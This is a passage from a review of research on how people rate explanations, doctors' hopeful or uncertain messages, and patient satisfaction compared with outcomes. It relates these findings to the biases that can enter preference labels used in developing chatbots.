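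Lim and Oppenheimer thought that people might want an explanation to be about as complex as the event. In one experiment, 286 people read short scenarios, such as a university having a great year, with either one supporting detail or three. They expected a satisfying explanation to be more complex when there were three details (5.59 on a nine-point scale, against 4.95). Longer scenarios might have made people expect longer explanations, so another experiment kept the number of details constant. In that experiment, 253 people read scenarios, some of which mixed good news with bad and so were harder to explain. People expected a more complex explanation for the mixed scenarios, by a similar margin (5.67 against 5.15).

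Those ratings are predictions about explanations that people had not seen. In the experiment closest to preference labels, 523 people rated how satisfied they were with explanations that earlier participants had written. Satisfaction rose with each step in complexity, by 0.52 points when the event was complex and by 0.24 when it was simple. People therefore tended to prefer more complex explanations even for simple events, which gives the matching idea only modest support. Nearly all the explanations gave one or two causes, and those that seemed complex described the causes in more depth rather than adding more. Their writers may also have put more effort into them, in which case readers could have been rewarding better work.

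Lim and Oppenheimer also cite meta-analyses by O'Keefe, in which people favoured arguments that refuted an opposing view over arguments that only acknowledged it. Extra material can also impress people for bad reasons, as when an explanation includes irrelevant neuroscience.

### Texts that are easy to read

Findings on ease of reading are more consistent, though with exceptions. In *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) gave lay people easy or difficult arguments for scientific claims. In one such study, the claims were about medicine, and the difficult texts were full of technical terms that the easy versions replaced with familiar words. Readers found the easy arguments more persuasive than the difficult ones. They were also more confident in their own evaluation and less inclined to turn to an expert.

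Scharrer and other colleagues later found the same pattern with real articles, some written for the general public and some for experts. The 73 participants were Germans with a range of educational backgrounds, according to Fradera at the British Psychological Society. The researchers suggested that simplified articles may make readers feel they already have a fairly complete picture, according to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*.

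Rewarding simplicity is partly reasonable, because a reader who can't follow an argument has little reason to accept its conclusion. But it is a mistake to think that understanding a claim is enough to judge it. Someone who reads "stiff neck" instead of "nuchal rigidity" understands the sentence better but has learned nothing about whether it is true.

The effect also depends on what readers already believe. In *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021) selected 43 students who firmly believed that humans cause climate change. Each student read four short texts. Two attributed climate change to human activity and two to natural causes, and each pair had one easy and one difficult text. The table gives the students' average ratings after reading, on seven-point scales.

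| Rating | Claim fits beliefs: easy vs difficult | Claim contradicts beliefs: easy vs difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim | 5.63 vs 4.79 | 3.16 vs 2.95 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 vs 3.95 | 3.26 vs 3.02 |
| Trust in own judgment | 4.56 vs 3.51 | 3.35 vs 3.05 |
| Wish to rely on an expert | 3.88 vs 4.86 | 4.67 vs 4.40 |

All four differences were statistically significant when the claims fitted the students' beliefs, and none were when the claims contradicted them. The sample was small, and for agreement, the contrast between the two kinds of claim fell just short of significance.

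The researchers also measured agreement before the students read anything. For claims that fitted the students' beliefs, agreement barely changed after an easy text (from 5.58 to 5.63) but fell after a difficult one (from 5.30 to 4.79). For these claims, jargon seems to have lowered agreement more than plain language raised it.

The students also had to explain their judgments. About a third mentioned how hard the text was when it was difficult, but 14% or fewer did when it was easy. A developer who asks raters for their reasons might therefore learn that jargon lowered their ratings, but not that easy wording raised them.

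The effect extends to video. Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, showed 179 students animated summaries of psychology studies, narrated either in plain language or in the words of the scientific abstract. Students found the plain versions more credible (5.16 against 4.56 out of seven) and felt better able to evaluate the studies (3.52 against 3.11). Plain language did not make them significantly more willing to decide without further information, and average willingness was low in both groups. A video that explained the bias beforehand made no detectable difference.

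Plain-language summaries can differ from abstracts in content as well as vocabulary, so some of the added credibility may have been deserved. A scientific style can also increase trust. Salzmann and colleagues cite work in which features such as references and details of methods made texts more credible. In one direct comparison, these features affected credibility, but ease of reading did not. Raters could therefore prefer an answer with citations even if they find it harder to read than a plainer one.

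### Feeling that one has learned

These reading experiments measured belief and confidence, but not learning. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) tested learning in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, a study of 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. The researchers randomly divided each course into two groups for two classes. In the first class, one group listened to a polished lecture in which the instructor solved the problems, while the other group tried to solve the problems together before hearing the solutions. The groups swapped methods for the second class. Both methods used the same handouts and solutions.

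After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a 12-question test. Test scores were 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, but ratings of learning were 0.56 standard deviations lower. If the students had voted on which class taught them more, most would probably have chosen the lecture. These are differences between the averages for two teaching methods, so they don't mean that the students who felt they had learned the most had learned the least.

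Deslauriers and colleagues think the smooth lecture misled students, who took their struggle in the active class as a sign that they weren't learning. In interviews, 15 of 17 students described the active class as disjointed compared with the lecture. Students who rated the instructor as more effective also felt they had learned more, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who feels they have learned a lot will naturally rate the teacher as effective.

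An earlier experiment that Deslauriers and colleagues cite varied only the delivery of a lecture. People watched a five-minute video of a lecturer who either spoke fluently or avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. Those who saw the poor speaker thought they would remember less, but both groups remembered equally well. Neither study varied how simple a text was, and the Harvard experiment changed what students did as well as what they heard. Still, the two studies suggest that a rater who says an answer taught them a lot may be reporting how easy it felt to take in.

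### Predicting which answer will win

People prefer simpler explanations in some tasks, but that doesn't mean raters will always choose the simpler of two answers. In the earlier headache example, answer B gives odds and warning signs but doesn't claim that the user has two illnesses at once, so Lombrozo's results give little reason to expect raters to choose the flat diagnosis in answer A. Some raters might prefer B for its extra detail, as Zemla's participants preferred fuller answers. If B described its warning signs in medical jargon, Scharrer's results suggest raters would prefer A, unless the jargon made B seem more scientific.

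Longer explanations also tend to be harder to read, so a rater may like an answer's additional causes but dislike its prose. Comparing a short answer with a long one can't separate these reactions. A researcher would have to vary the number of causes and the difficulty of the wording independently, and know which explanation was correct. Without such a test for the kind of question being rated, a developer who gave every complex answer a fixed bonus would correct some labels and make others worse.

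## Experiments with patients: reassurance, bad news and admitted doubt

The people who predicted baseball games or diagnosed aliens had little reason to fear the answer. Medical researchers have run similar comparisons with cancer patients, parents of premature babies and members of the public, usually by showing them filmed consultations. Some of these trials vary how hopeful the doctor is, and others vary how openly he admits doubt.

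### A hopeful doctor and a blunt one

In *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion*, Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues (2015) showed two videos, each about four minutes long, to 100 patients with advanced cancer at a Houston clinic. In each video, an actor playing a doctor talked to a woman with advanced cancer who had already had several courses of chemotherapy and was too weak to be a good candidate for more. The blunt doctor told her explicitly that there were no further treatment options. The hopeful doctor spoke vaguely about possible future treatments and said she might be able to have more treatment if her physical condition improved.

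The researchers tried to keep everything else the same. Both doctors made five empathetic statements and held the same posture. Two similar-looking actors each recorded both scripts, so that a preference for one actor could not decide the result. After each video, patients rated the doctor on five scales, such as warm to cold and caring to uncaring. The total ranged from 0 (best) to 50 (worst).

The hopeful doctor had a median compassion score of 15 and the blunt doctor 23, with lower scores meaning more compassion. After seeing both, 57 patients preferred the hopeful doctor, 22 preferred the blunt one and 21 had no preference. The hopeful message also led more patients to rate the doctor as trustworthy (63, compared with 39 after the blunt message) and able (73, compared with 50).

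The hopeful message was vague but not plainly false, since the woman might have qualified for more treatment if she had regained her strength, and the doctor didn't promise that she would. This makes the trial poor evidence that patients prefer a lie. A more plausible worry is that she would go home believing that more chemotherapy was a realistic prospect, but the researchers didn't ask viewers what they thought her chances were. The comparison also can't separate the appeal of hope from the shock of hearing that nothing was left to try.

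Before watching the videos, patients reported how much they wanted realistic or optimistic information. Their answers were not significantly associated with how compassionate they found the doctors, though a trial of 100 patients could have missed a modest association. Even so, developers should be wary of assuming that raters who ask for realism will rate realistic answers higher.

### The order of the videos

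Tanco and colleagues randomized the order of the videos because patients in two of their group's earlier trials, on doctors' posture, had tended to prefer whichever doctor they saw second. Patients in this trial also tended to prefer the second doctor. The table gives median compassion scores, where lower scores mean patients rated the doctor as more compassionate.

| Message | Seen first | Seen second |
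|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 19 | 10 |
| Blunt | 26 | 17 |

The hopeful message improved the score by seven points whether patients saw it first or second, but being seen second improved the score by nine. Among the 50 patients who saw the hopeful doctor first, the blunt doctor had a slightly better median score (17 against 19, where lower is better). If every patient had watched the videos in that order, the researchers might have concluded that bluntness does no harm.

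The first-video scores give the cleanest comparison, since patients gave them before seeing another video. The average scores for the two doctors differed by 0.535 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient who saw the hopeful doctor would give a better rating than one who saw the blunt doctor about 65% of the time.

Tanco and colleagues suggest that patients may need to hear a hard conversation twice before they can accept it, which would make the later doctor seem more thoughtful. They also note that the order effect does not appear in all studies of this kind. Anyone who collects preference labels should at least randomize the order of the answers, because a company that always showed its new model's answer second could mistake an order effect for an improvement in the model.

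### After a bad outcome

In *The Effect of Message Content and Clinical Outcome on Patients' Perception*, Tanco, Azhar and colleagues (2018) tested whether ratings change once patients learn the outcome. Another 128 patients with advanced cancer watched a video of a hopeful or a less hopeful doctor, and gave ratings before and after reading that the patient in the video had done badly.

Ratings of compassion did not change detectably for either doctor. An earlier conference summary by Tanco, Azhar and colleagues, *The effect of message content and clinical outcome on patients' perceptions*, gives the sizes of the other changes. Patients' overall impression fell by 0.79 points for the hopeful doctor and 1.17 for the less hopeful one, and their ratings of professionalism fell by 0.88 and 0.76, respectively. Their willingness to choose the hopeful doctor also fell by 0.29 points, both for themselves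 and for their families.

The hopeful doctor therefore probably kept any lead he had in compassion, but he became less appealing as a choice of doctor. These figures give only the change in each doctor's ratings, so it is unclear whether he was still the more attractive choice.

The less hopeful doctor's ratings also fell after the bad outcome, even though it was consistent with what he had told the patient. In the experiments on advice, feedback led participants to mark down confident advisers who had been wrong. Here the bad news seems to have counted against both doctors, including the one who had given fair warning, though some of the fall may have come from answering the same questions twice. Waiting for outcomes might improve ratings, but only if raters judge whether the advice was sound instead of blaming the adviser for what happened.

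### The same odds in hopeful and grim words

In the Houston trial, the two doctors gave somewhat different information, but Forth, Hammerle and colleagues (2024) kept the odds identical in *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Message Framing in Communicating Prognosis to Parents*. They showed 220 parents of children born very prematurely two videos in which a doctor tells a couple that their premature baby has had a severe brain haemorrhage. In both, the baby has a 50% chance of survival and, if it survives, a 50% chance of impairment. The optimistic version gives the chances of survival and of life without impairment, while the pessimistic one gives the risks of death and of impaired survival.

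Of the 220 parents, 196 preferred the optimistic version. Parents who saw it first rated the doctor's compassion at 34.5 on average, on a scale from 5 to 50 where higher is better, while those who saw the pessimistic version first rated it at 14.9. The difference is about two standard deviations, roughly four times as large as in the Houston trial.

The results can't be attributed to the wording alone, because the actor's manner matched the message in each version. The participants were parents whose premature babies had survived, on average about six years earlier. They may have trusted hopeful doctors more than parents who had lost a child would.

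Parents given the optimistic version were more likely to recall the survival figure correctly, and the two groups did not differ significantly in recalling the risk of impairment. The optimistic group also felt better informed (5.0 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale). However, they considered the prognosis more favourable (3.2 against 2.5), although the odds were the same. A rater who prefers hopeful wording may therefore be choosing an answer that is just as accurate but can leave a rosier impression.

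The order mattered in this trial too. After adjustment, the estimated preference for the optimistic version was 96% when it came second and 82% when it came first. Parents' anxiety rose by about the same amount after the first version, whichever it was. It then fell if the second version was the optimistic one and stayed the same if it was the pessimistic one. Relief may therefore explain part of the order effect here.

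*The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*, a review, describes a study in which patients were more likely to find an explanation of life expectancy reassuring and helpful if it gave best, typical and worst cases instead of a single median survival time. A range conveys more uncertainty than a single figure, but it also includes the possibility of a good outcome. The review also gives a reason to include bad news. In another study, patients were more likely to agree with their oncologist about the chance of cure if the oncologist had made at least one pessimistic statement. Optimistic statements made no such difference.

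### Filmed patients and real ones

The filmed trials can show cause and effect because the researchers randomly assigned what each viewer saw. But the viewers were judging someone else's consultation, and Tanco and colleagues told their participants that the messages were unrelated to their own disease. The viewers were therefore much like paid annotators, who judge answers to other people's questions. Users who rate a chatbot's answer to their own question are more like patients leaving a real appointment.

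Tranberg, Ekedahl and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of “bad news” and “neutral/good news” on patients' perception*, collected ratings after real appointments at a Swedish cancer department. The 31 patients who had received bad news, such as a relapse, gave their doctors a median empathy score of 44 out of 50, compared with 48 among the 155 who had received neutral or good news. The difference was statistically significant but small, even though the news was about the patients themselves.

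This comparison has the opposite weakness, because no one can assign relapses at random. The patients who got bad news were more often women and more often had cancers that doctors were no longer trying to cure. Doctors also spent longer on bad news (a median of 45 minutes against 30) and may have used the extra time to comfort patients, which would have reduced the effect. Or they may have concentrated on the message and paid less attention to the patient, in which case the lower ratings were partly deserved. Most scores were also near the top of the scale, which left little room for good news to raise them.

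### When doctors admit doubt

A doctor can disappoint a patient just by admitting that he doesn't know what is wrong. *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care and Its Impact* (Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 19 studies of how doctors outside hospitals express such doubt and how patients respond. The results were mixed, partly because researchers had counted very different statements as doubt, from "I don't know" to "this might be".

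In one of these studies, from 2002, Ogden and colleagues surveyed 66 British general practitioners and 550 patients. The questionnaire listed 14 ways a doctor might reveal uncertainty, six of them spoken and eight actions. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how each would affect a patient's confidence in the doctor (method described in Cox, Miller and colleagues, 2021, *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care*).

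Doctors and patients both thought that remarks such as "Let's see what happens" would damage confidence the most, and patients expected spoken doubt to do more harm than doctors expected. Both groups regarded looking something up in a book or on a computer as harmless or even helpful, but thought that asking a nurse for advice would lower confidence. The patients who objected most to expressions of doubt tended to be younger, of lower social class and less familiar with their doctor.

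People may object less to a doctor's ignorance than to an apparent lack of a plan. "Let's see what happens" doesn't mention ignorance, whereas a doctor who reaches for a book reveals it but also tries to remedy it. A chatbot that searches for an answer might avoid the penalty for the same reason. However, Ogden's respondents read about the doctor's behavior on a questionnaire and guessed how they would react, and such guesses can be wrong.

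Bhise, Meyer and Menon (2018), in *Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, gave each of 71 parents one of three written accounts of a doctor who could not be certain why a child had had abdominal pain for three weeks. The doctor either said outright that he was not sure, named a most likely cause or listed several possible diseases. Parents who read the outright admission considered the doctor less competent and trusted him less than those who read the less explicit wordings.

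This resembles the difference between self-doubt and stated odds in the experiments on advice, although Bhise's doctor gave no numbers. Parents accepted "most likely", whereas sports fans had marked down "probably". Because all three of Bhise's doctors were uncertain in some way, the experiment can't show how parents' responses to any of them would compare with their response to a firm diagnosis.

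#### A preference for the less certain doctor

Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, made that comparison more directly. They asked 111 members of the British public to watch two videos of a doctor discussing either a headache or a change in bowel habits. In one version, he expressed uncertainty about the diagnosis in several ways and discussed other possible diagnoses, while in the other he acknowledged none.

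About 64% preferred the doctor who voiced more uncertainty (95% confidence interval 55% to 73%). Among those who watched the headache videos, 39 of 57 preferred him. In these experiments, the headache comparison is the closest match to the earlier example of the two headache answers.

More viewers preferred the doctor who mentioned cancer, even though their worry was 1.14 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 after his video. Some wrote that they had found it more worrying but still preferred to know. Others found it more reassuring because they learned that the doctor had considered cancer and thought it unlikely. The researchers detected no change in trust, satisfaction or how competent the doctor seemed.

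Viewers reacted in opposite ways to the same words, which the averages don't show. One viewer thought that "likely" and "unlikely" made the doctor seem "more honest". Another took his offer of a further test, if the patient came back, as a sign of "lack of confidence". A viewer who preferred the other version complained that the doctor had called cancer unlikely but had not said it definitely wasn't cancer, which he could not honestly have said.

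The most common reason for preferring the more uncertain doctor was that he gave more information. He also explained his reasoning and named other diagnoses, so the videos don't isolate the effect of doubt. The same problem arises in real appointments. *Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters* found that doctors voiced doubt in 71% of visits and that patients were more satisfied when they did. But doctors who voiced doubt also gave more information and did more to involve the patient, and doubt was not associated with satisfaction once the researchers controlled for such behaviour. The review by Dahm and colleagues includes another study, of 100 doctors and 4,746 patients, in which doctors who said "I don't know" did not get lower ratings.

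The viewers in Cox's experiment were not typical of all patients. About three quarters had a university degree and two thirds were over 50, though the researchers found no association between education and preference. They also found no significant order effect. The more uncertain doctor won about 71% of the votes when he appeared first and 56% when he appeared second, so any order effect was in the opposite direction from the one in the Houston trial.

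#### Does the doctor's sex matter?

Whether a doctor's doubt lowers patient satisfaction may depend on the doctor's gender. *When physician-expressed uncertainty leads to patient dissatisfaction* (2013) reports two Swiss studies. In the first, 120 healthy people imagined being the patient of a doctor who expressed more or less uncertainty. In the second, researchers filmed 36 doctors with 69 real patients. In both studies, doubt was associated with lower satisfaction only when the doctor was a woman. In the real consultations, the patient also had to be a man.

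The researchers had predicted this pattern, which makes it somewhat more credible than one found by searching the data. But the study had only 69 patients, an average of about 17 for each of the four combinations of doctor's and patient's sex. Other results also conflict with it. Blanch, Hall and colleagues (2009) showed recordings of medical students to 244 people who imagined being the patient, and a student's doubt reduced their satisfaction more when the student was a man.

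Blanch-Hartigan, van Eeden and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of communication about uncertainty and oncologist gender on the physician-patient relationship*, showed former cancer patients in the Netherlands videos that varied the oncologist's sex, words and body language. Body language that conveyed doubt reduced trust and made viewers more inclined to seek a second opinion, but neither spoken doubt nor the oncologist's sex affected trust. When patients penalise doubt in face-to-face consultations, they may therefore be reacting partly to a hesitant manner, which a written answer can convey only through its wording.

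### Hope moves ratings more than doubt does

In three of the filmed trials, viewers watched both versions and then said which they preferred. The results differ considerably.

| Study | What varied | Preferred version | Effect on ratings of the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanco and colleagues | Vague hope or a blunt message | Hopeful 57%, blunt 22%, no preference 21% | Compassion better by 7 points out of 50 (first video) |
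| Forth and colleagues | Same odds in hopeful or grim terms | Hopeful 89%, grim 11% | Compassion better by 20 points on a scale from 5 to 50 |
| Cox and colleagues | More or less voiced uncertainty | More 64%, less 36% | No detectable change in trust, competence or satisfaction |

Hope affected ratings substantially, but admitted doubt had little or no effect. Cox's null results are fairly informative despite the small sample, because the 99% confidence intervals rule out a fall of more than about a third of a point in trust, satisfaction or perceived competence on a scale from 0 to 10. The study would probably have detected a drop as large as the one for Tanco's blunt doctor.

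This comparison may understate the effect of hope, though, because Cox did not measure compassion, the quality on which a comforting message would most obviously score higher. The stakes also differed. Tanco's doctors were discussing whether a dying woman had any treatment left, while Cox's doctor thought a serious illness unlikely in both versions, so admitting some doubt did not take away much comfort. Saying "I can't rule out cancer" might lower a doctor's ratings far more if cancer were a strong possibility.

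None of these trials made people choose between a comforting answer and one they knew to be more accurate. Cox's viewers came closest, since most of them accepted extra worry in return for a fuller explanation. Tanco's patients had no comparable reason to choose the blunt doctor, because they couldn't tell from the videos that the hope was slim.

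## Satisfaction scores compared with outcomes in medicine and teaching

Hospitals and universities routinely ask patients and students to rate the people who treat or teach them. Researchers can compare these ratings with separately measured outcomes, such as whether a patient understood the treatment, how long patients lived or how students did in later courses. These raters were judging their own care or teaching, unlike the viewers of filmed consultations. Patients and doctors usually choose each other, and sicker patients get different care, so a link between ratings and outcomes can have several explanations.

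### Patients who thought chemotherapy might cure them

Chemotherapy can extend the lives of people with metastatic lung or colorectal cancer by weeks or months, but it doesn't cure them. *Patients’ Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (Weeks, Catalano and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,193 American patients who had chosen to have chemotherapy. A few months after diagnosis, interviewers asked them how likely they had thought a cure was after talking with their doctors. Of those with lung cancer, 69% didn't answer "not at all likely", nor did 81% of those with colorectal cancer. These figures include people who answered "a little likely" or "don't know" or refused to answer, so they don't mean that most patients expected a cure.

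The patients also reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, gave them as much information as they wanted, encouraged questions and treated them with respect. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100. The table shows the share of patients at each score level who did not say that a cure was "not at all likely".

| Score for doctors' communication | Lung cancer | Colorectal cancer |
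|---|---|---|
| 0–79 | 61% | 72% |
| 80–99 | 69% | 77% |
| 100 | 74% | 85% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences such as race, education and type of cancer, patients who gave a perfect score had 1.90 times the odds of a mistaken answer of those who gave less than 80. For example, if 61% of a group are mistaken, the odds are about 1.6 to 1. Odds 1.9 times as high are about 3 to 1, or 75% mistaken. The results were similar when the researchers counted only the answer "very likely" as a mistake.

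Weeks and colleagues suggest that patients see doctors as better communicators when the doctors are more optimistic about chemotherapy. That would fit the video trials, in which cancer patients found a hopeful doctor more compassionate than a blunt one. But the researchers had no recordings of the conversations, and other studies suggest that oncologists usually tell patients when a cancer is incurable. A cheerful patient might rate his doctor highly and expect the treatment to work regardless of what the doctor said. The survey also asked whether patients got as much information as they wanted. A doctor who said little about the prognosis to a patient who preferred not to hear it could deserve full marks on that question and still leave the patient mistaken about the prognosis.

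Weinfurt, Kim and Meropol (2013), in *Talking with Patients about Dying*, questioned whether the patients were mistaken. In their own research on early-phase cancer trials, the most optimistic patients commonly explained their answers by saying it was important to express a positive attitude, rather than by describing their prognosis. Patients also gave higher expectations when asked about their own chances than when asked how often a treatment helps people in general. Some of Weeks's patients may therefore have known that chemotherapy would not cure them but been unwilling to tell an interviewer. If the same hopeful attitude led them to praise their doctors, it could also explain part of the link with ratings.

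Weeks and colleagues acknowledged that patients might have answered more optimistically than they felt, but pointed out that 20% to 30% did tell the interviewer that a cure was not at all likely. Low ratings were not a reliable sign of honest doctors either, since most patients who gave them also gave mistaken answers about a cure.

False hope can harm patients. In their reply to letters about the study, Smith and Longo, who had written an editorial on it, described earlier work by Weeks. In that work, patients who overestimated their survival lived no longer than more realistic patients, but they were more likely to die in hospital and had more aggressive treatment at the end, including attempts at resuscitation. Smith and Longo doubted that honesty drives patients away. In their experience, patients rarely leave a practice to find a less truthful doctor.

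### Satisfaction and survival

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) looked for a link between satisfaction and health in a national survey of 51,946 American adults. In the first year, people rated their health care and reported how often their doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. The researchers then compared the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied, adjusting for age, income, insurance, health, earlier medical spending and other differences.

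In the second year, the most satisfied patients had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission than the least satisfied. Their care cost 8.8% more overall, and their prescription drugs cost 9.1% more. The researchers also tracked deaths among 36,428 people for an average of 3.9 years. The most satisfied patients died at a rate 26% higher than the least satisfied (hazard ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.53).

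Fenton and colleagues suggested that some satisfied patients may be getting too much care. Patients often ask for tests and drugs of little medical value, and doctors often agree. This tends to please the patients, but unnecessary treatment can harm them. Satisfaction might instead be a sign of illness, because sick people depend more on their doctors, so the researchers repeated the analysis without people who had both poor self-rated health and at least three chronic diseases. The hazard ratio rose to 1.44.

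#### The critics' case

Hays (2015), in *Can patients be satisfied to death?*, argued that the survey could still have missed differences in how ill people were. Sicker patients may need more information and get more of their doctors' time, so illness could raise both satisfaction and death rates without either causing the other. Hays also thought the effect was too large to believe, since it made good experiences with doctors look more dangerous than major chronic diseases.

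That comparison is less informative than it seems because the analysis already adjusted for people's general health and use of care, which account for much of the danger of a chronic disease. After that adjustment, the disease itself can look almost harmless.

Hays's other objections led to a reanalysis of the same data, *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* (Xu, Buta and colleagues, 2015), which Hays co-wrote. The researchers separated deaths that good medical care can prevent from those it can't, such as deaths from end-stage pancreatic cancer. Only 21% of the 1,287 deaths analysed were preventable in this sense. Satisfaction was significantly associated only with the unpreventable deaths, whereas one might expect the link to be strongest for preventable deaths if satisfied patients died because of the care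 they received.

Hays reported almost the same hazard ratio for preventable deaths (1.23) as for the rest (1.26). The first was not statistically significant, but it was based on only about 270 deaths, so the reanalysis doesn't show that satisfaction was unrelated to preventable deaths. It does suggest that something other than the quality of care, such as undetected illness, could explain both figures. However, unnecessary treatment might still have hastened deaths that good care could not have prevented, so separating the two groups of deaths doesn't rule out Fenton's explanation.

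More than half of the patients in the most satisfied quarter also gave lower ratings a year later, and over half of the deaths came more than two years after the original rating. Patients who were in the most satisfied quarter both times had a hazard ratio for death of only 1.09 compared with those in the least satisfied quarter both times, which was not statistically significant. Of the five survey questions, only whether doctors spent enough time with the patient was significantly associated with mortality on its own. This fits Hays's idea that doctors give more time to sicker patients.

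#### A larger study

Fenton's group studied the question again in Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019), *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*. They followed 92,952 adults and counted deaths within two years of the survey. When they adjusted only for social and demographic differences, satisfaction was not associated with mortality. After they also adjusted for self-rated health, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying than the least satisfied quarter. Further adjustment for smoking, chronic diseases and use of medical care hardly changed this result.

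Jerant and colleagues argued that if illness explained the link, adjusting for health should have weakened it. But the adjustment itself might have created the link, because satisfied patients also rated their own health more highly. If some people answer every question generously, a generous rater who calls his health "good" may be sicker than a harsh rater who gives the same answer. Comparing the two would then make satisfaction look dangerous. The later adjustments for hospital stays and prescriptions count against this explanation but can't rule it out. The link appeared only in women, which the researchers had not predicted and could not explain.

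Other research has found little sign that patients generally reward wasteful care. *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* found that doctors whose patients received more care of little medical value did not get better ratings overall, and their patients more often reported that appointments ran late. Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014) reviewed the wider literature in *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* and concluded that better patient experiences are associated with better clinical outcomes, safer hospital care and closer adherence to recommended treatment.

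Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Hays (2016) listed the review and the reanalysis as responses from the team behind the survey questions that Fenton had used, while Jerant was defending his own group's earlier result. Overall, the evidence gives little reason to think that pleasing patients generally shortens their lives. But even if higher ratings go with better care on average, they may not be accurate for every kind of care. Hays considers patients the best source of information about whether doctors communicate well and treat people with respect. Patients are less able to judge whether a drug was necessary.

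### Doctors who are comfortable with uncertainty

Begin, Hidrue and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Self-reported Primary Care Physician Tolerance for Uncertainty*, asked 217 primary care doctors at a Boston hospital whether they found the uncertainty in patient care disconcerting. They compared the doctors' answers with ratings from 8,531 patients. Doctors who were comfortable with uncertainty got the top overall rating from 85.8% of patients, while the middle group got it from 81.5% and the uncomfortable group from 81.7%.

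After adjustment for differences between patients, the comfortable doctors still scored significantly higher than the middle group, both overall and for listening carefully. Their advantage over the uncomfortable doctors remained but was no longer statistically significant. The uncomfortable doctors scored slightly higher than the middle group, so the adjusted ratings did not rise steadily with comfort with uncertainty.

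These results don't suggest that patients give lower ratings to doctors who tolerate uncertainty. But the researchers measured how the doctors felt about uncertainty, not what they told patients, and the two may differ. For example, a doctor who is comfortable with uncertainty may still speak firmly. The comfortable doctors were also more experienced (a median of 20 years since training, compared with 16 for the uncomfortable ones), which may have raised their ratings.

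### Antibiotics for colds

Antibiotics don't help with most acute respiratory infections, which are viral, but many patients want them anyway. Antibiotic prescriptions are therefore a useful test of whether patients give higher ratings to care they hoped for than to care that is good for them.

Healthcare Dive reported on a Cleveland Clinic study of 8,437 video and phone consultations for respiratory infections, about 66% of which ended with an antibiotic prescription. Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, later examined 47,695 rated video visits for colds, similar infections or bronchitis, excluding patients with another condition that might have called for antibiotics. The telemedicine practice had trained its doctors to avoid unnecessary antibiotics and explain why, and only 14.8%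 of these visits ended with an antibiotic prescription. The table shows how many patients gave the top rating.

| What the patient received | Cleveland Clinic study | Kambam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 91% | 97.7% |
| Other medicine | 86% | 95.6% |
| No prescription | 72% | 92.4% |

Patients in both studies were happier with an antibiotic, but they also preferred another medicine, such as a cough remedy or nasal spray, to nothing. They may therefore have been happier partly because the doctor did something.

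In Kambam and colleagues' data, about 7.6% of patients who left without a prescription gave fewer than five stars, compared with 2.3% of those who left with an antibiotic. One-star ratings were rare in both groups, but there were 265 among the 10,967 visits without a prescription and only 10 among the 7,074 with an antibiotic. The researchers doubted whether such small differences mattered, since even patients without a prescription nearly always gave five stars. That is a fair point about one patient's experience, but when nearly all ratings are perfect, the few lower ratings determine who ranks higher.

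According to Infection Control Today, an English general practice that prescribed 25% fewer antibiotics than average would fall from the middle of the national satisfaction rankings to about the 44th or 45th percentile.

#### Does the antibiotic cause the higher rating?

A doctor who prescribes antibiotics freely may also differ from other doctors in other ways, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the prescription itself. Trials of delayed prescriptions give better evidence. They compare patients given antibiotics at once with patients asked to wait and see whether they still need them. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* includes three such comparisons.

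| Comparison | Satisfied: delayed vs immediate | Believed antibiotics work: delayed vs immediate |
|---|---|---|
| Arroll and colleagues | 96% vs 94% | 76% vs 76% |
| Little and colleagues, earlier trial | 93% vs 96% | 60% vs 87% |
| Little and colleagues, later trial | 77% vs 91% | 46% vs 76% |

Satisfaction fell clearly in only one of the three. In that trial, the patients who had to wait were less satisfied but also less likely to believe that antibiotics work for such infections, which is closer to the truth for most of them. Ranking the approaches by satisfaction would have favoured the one that left more patients with a mistaken belief. The earlier trial by Little and colleagues produced a similar improvement in beliefs without a clear fall in satisfaction, so doctors don't always have to choose between satisfying patients and correcting their beliefs.

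Satisfaction also depends on what patients want beforehand. In *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of people with coughs in several countries, 95% of patients were satisfied. Only those who had hoped for antibiotics were less satisfied when they didn't get them. *Association of antibiotics with veteran visit satisfaction and antibiotic expectations* found nearly the same satisfaction among American veterans who received an antibiotic (67.7 points) and those who didn't (66.9). Veterans who had expected one were 4.4 points less satisfied. An average over all patients can therefore hide lower scores from the minority who wanted a particular answer. Some chatbot users similarly ask a question hoping to hear "yes".

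### Professors and later courses

Students normally choose their professors, which makes it hard to tell whether good results come from the teaching or from the students. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying the United States Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to sections of its core courses.

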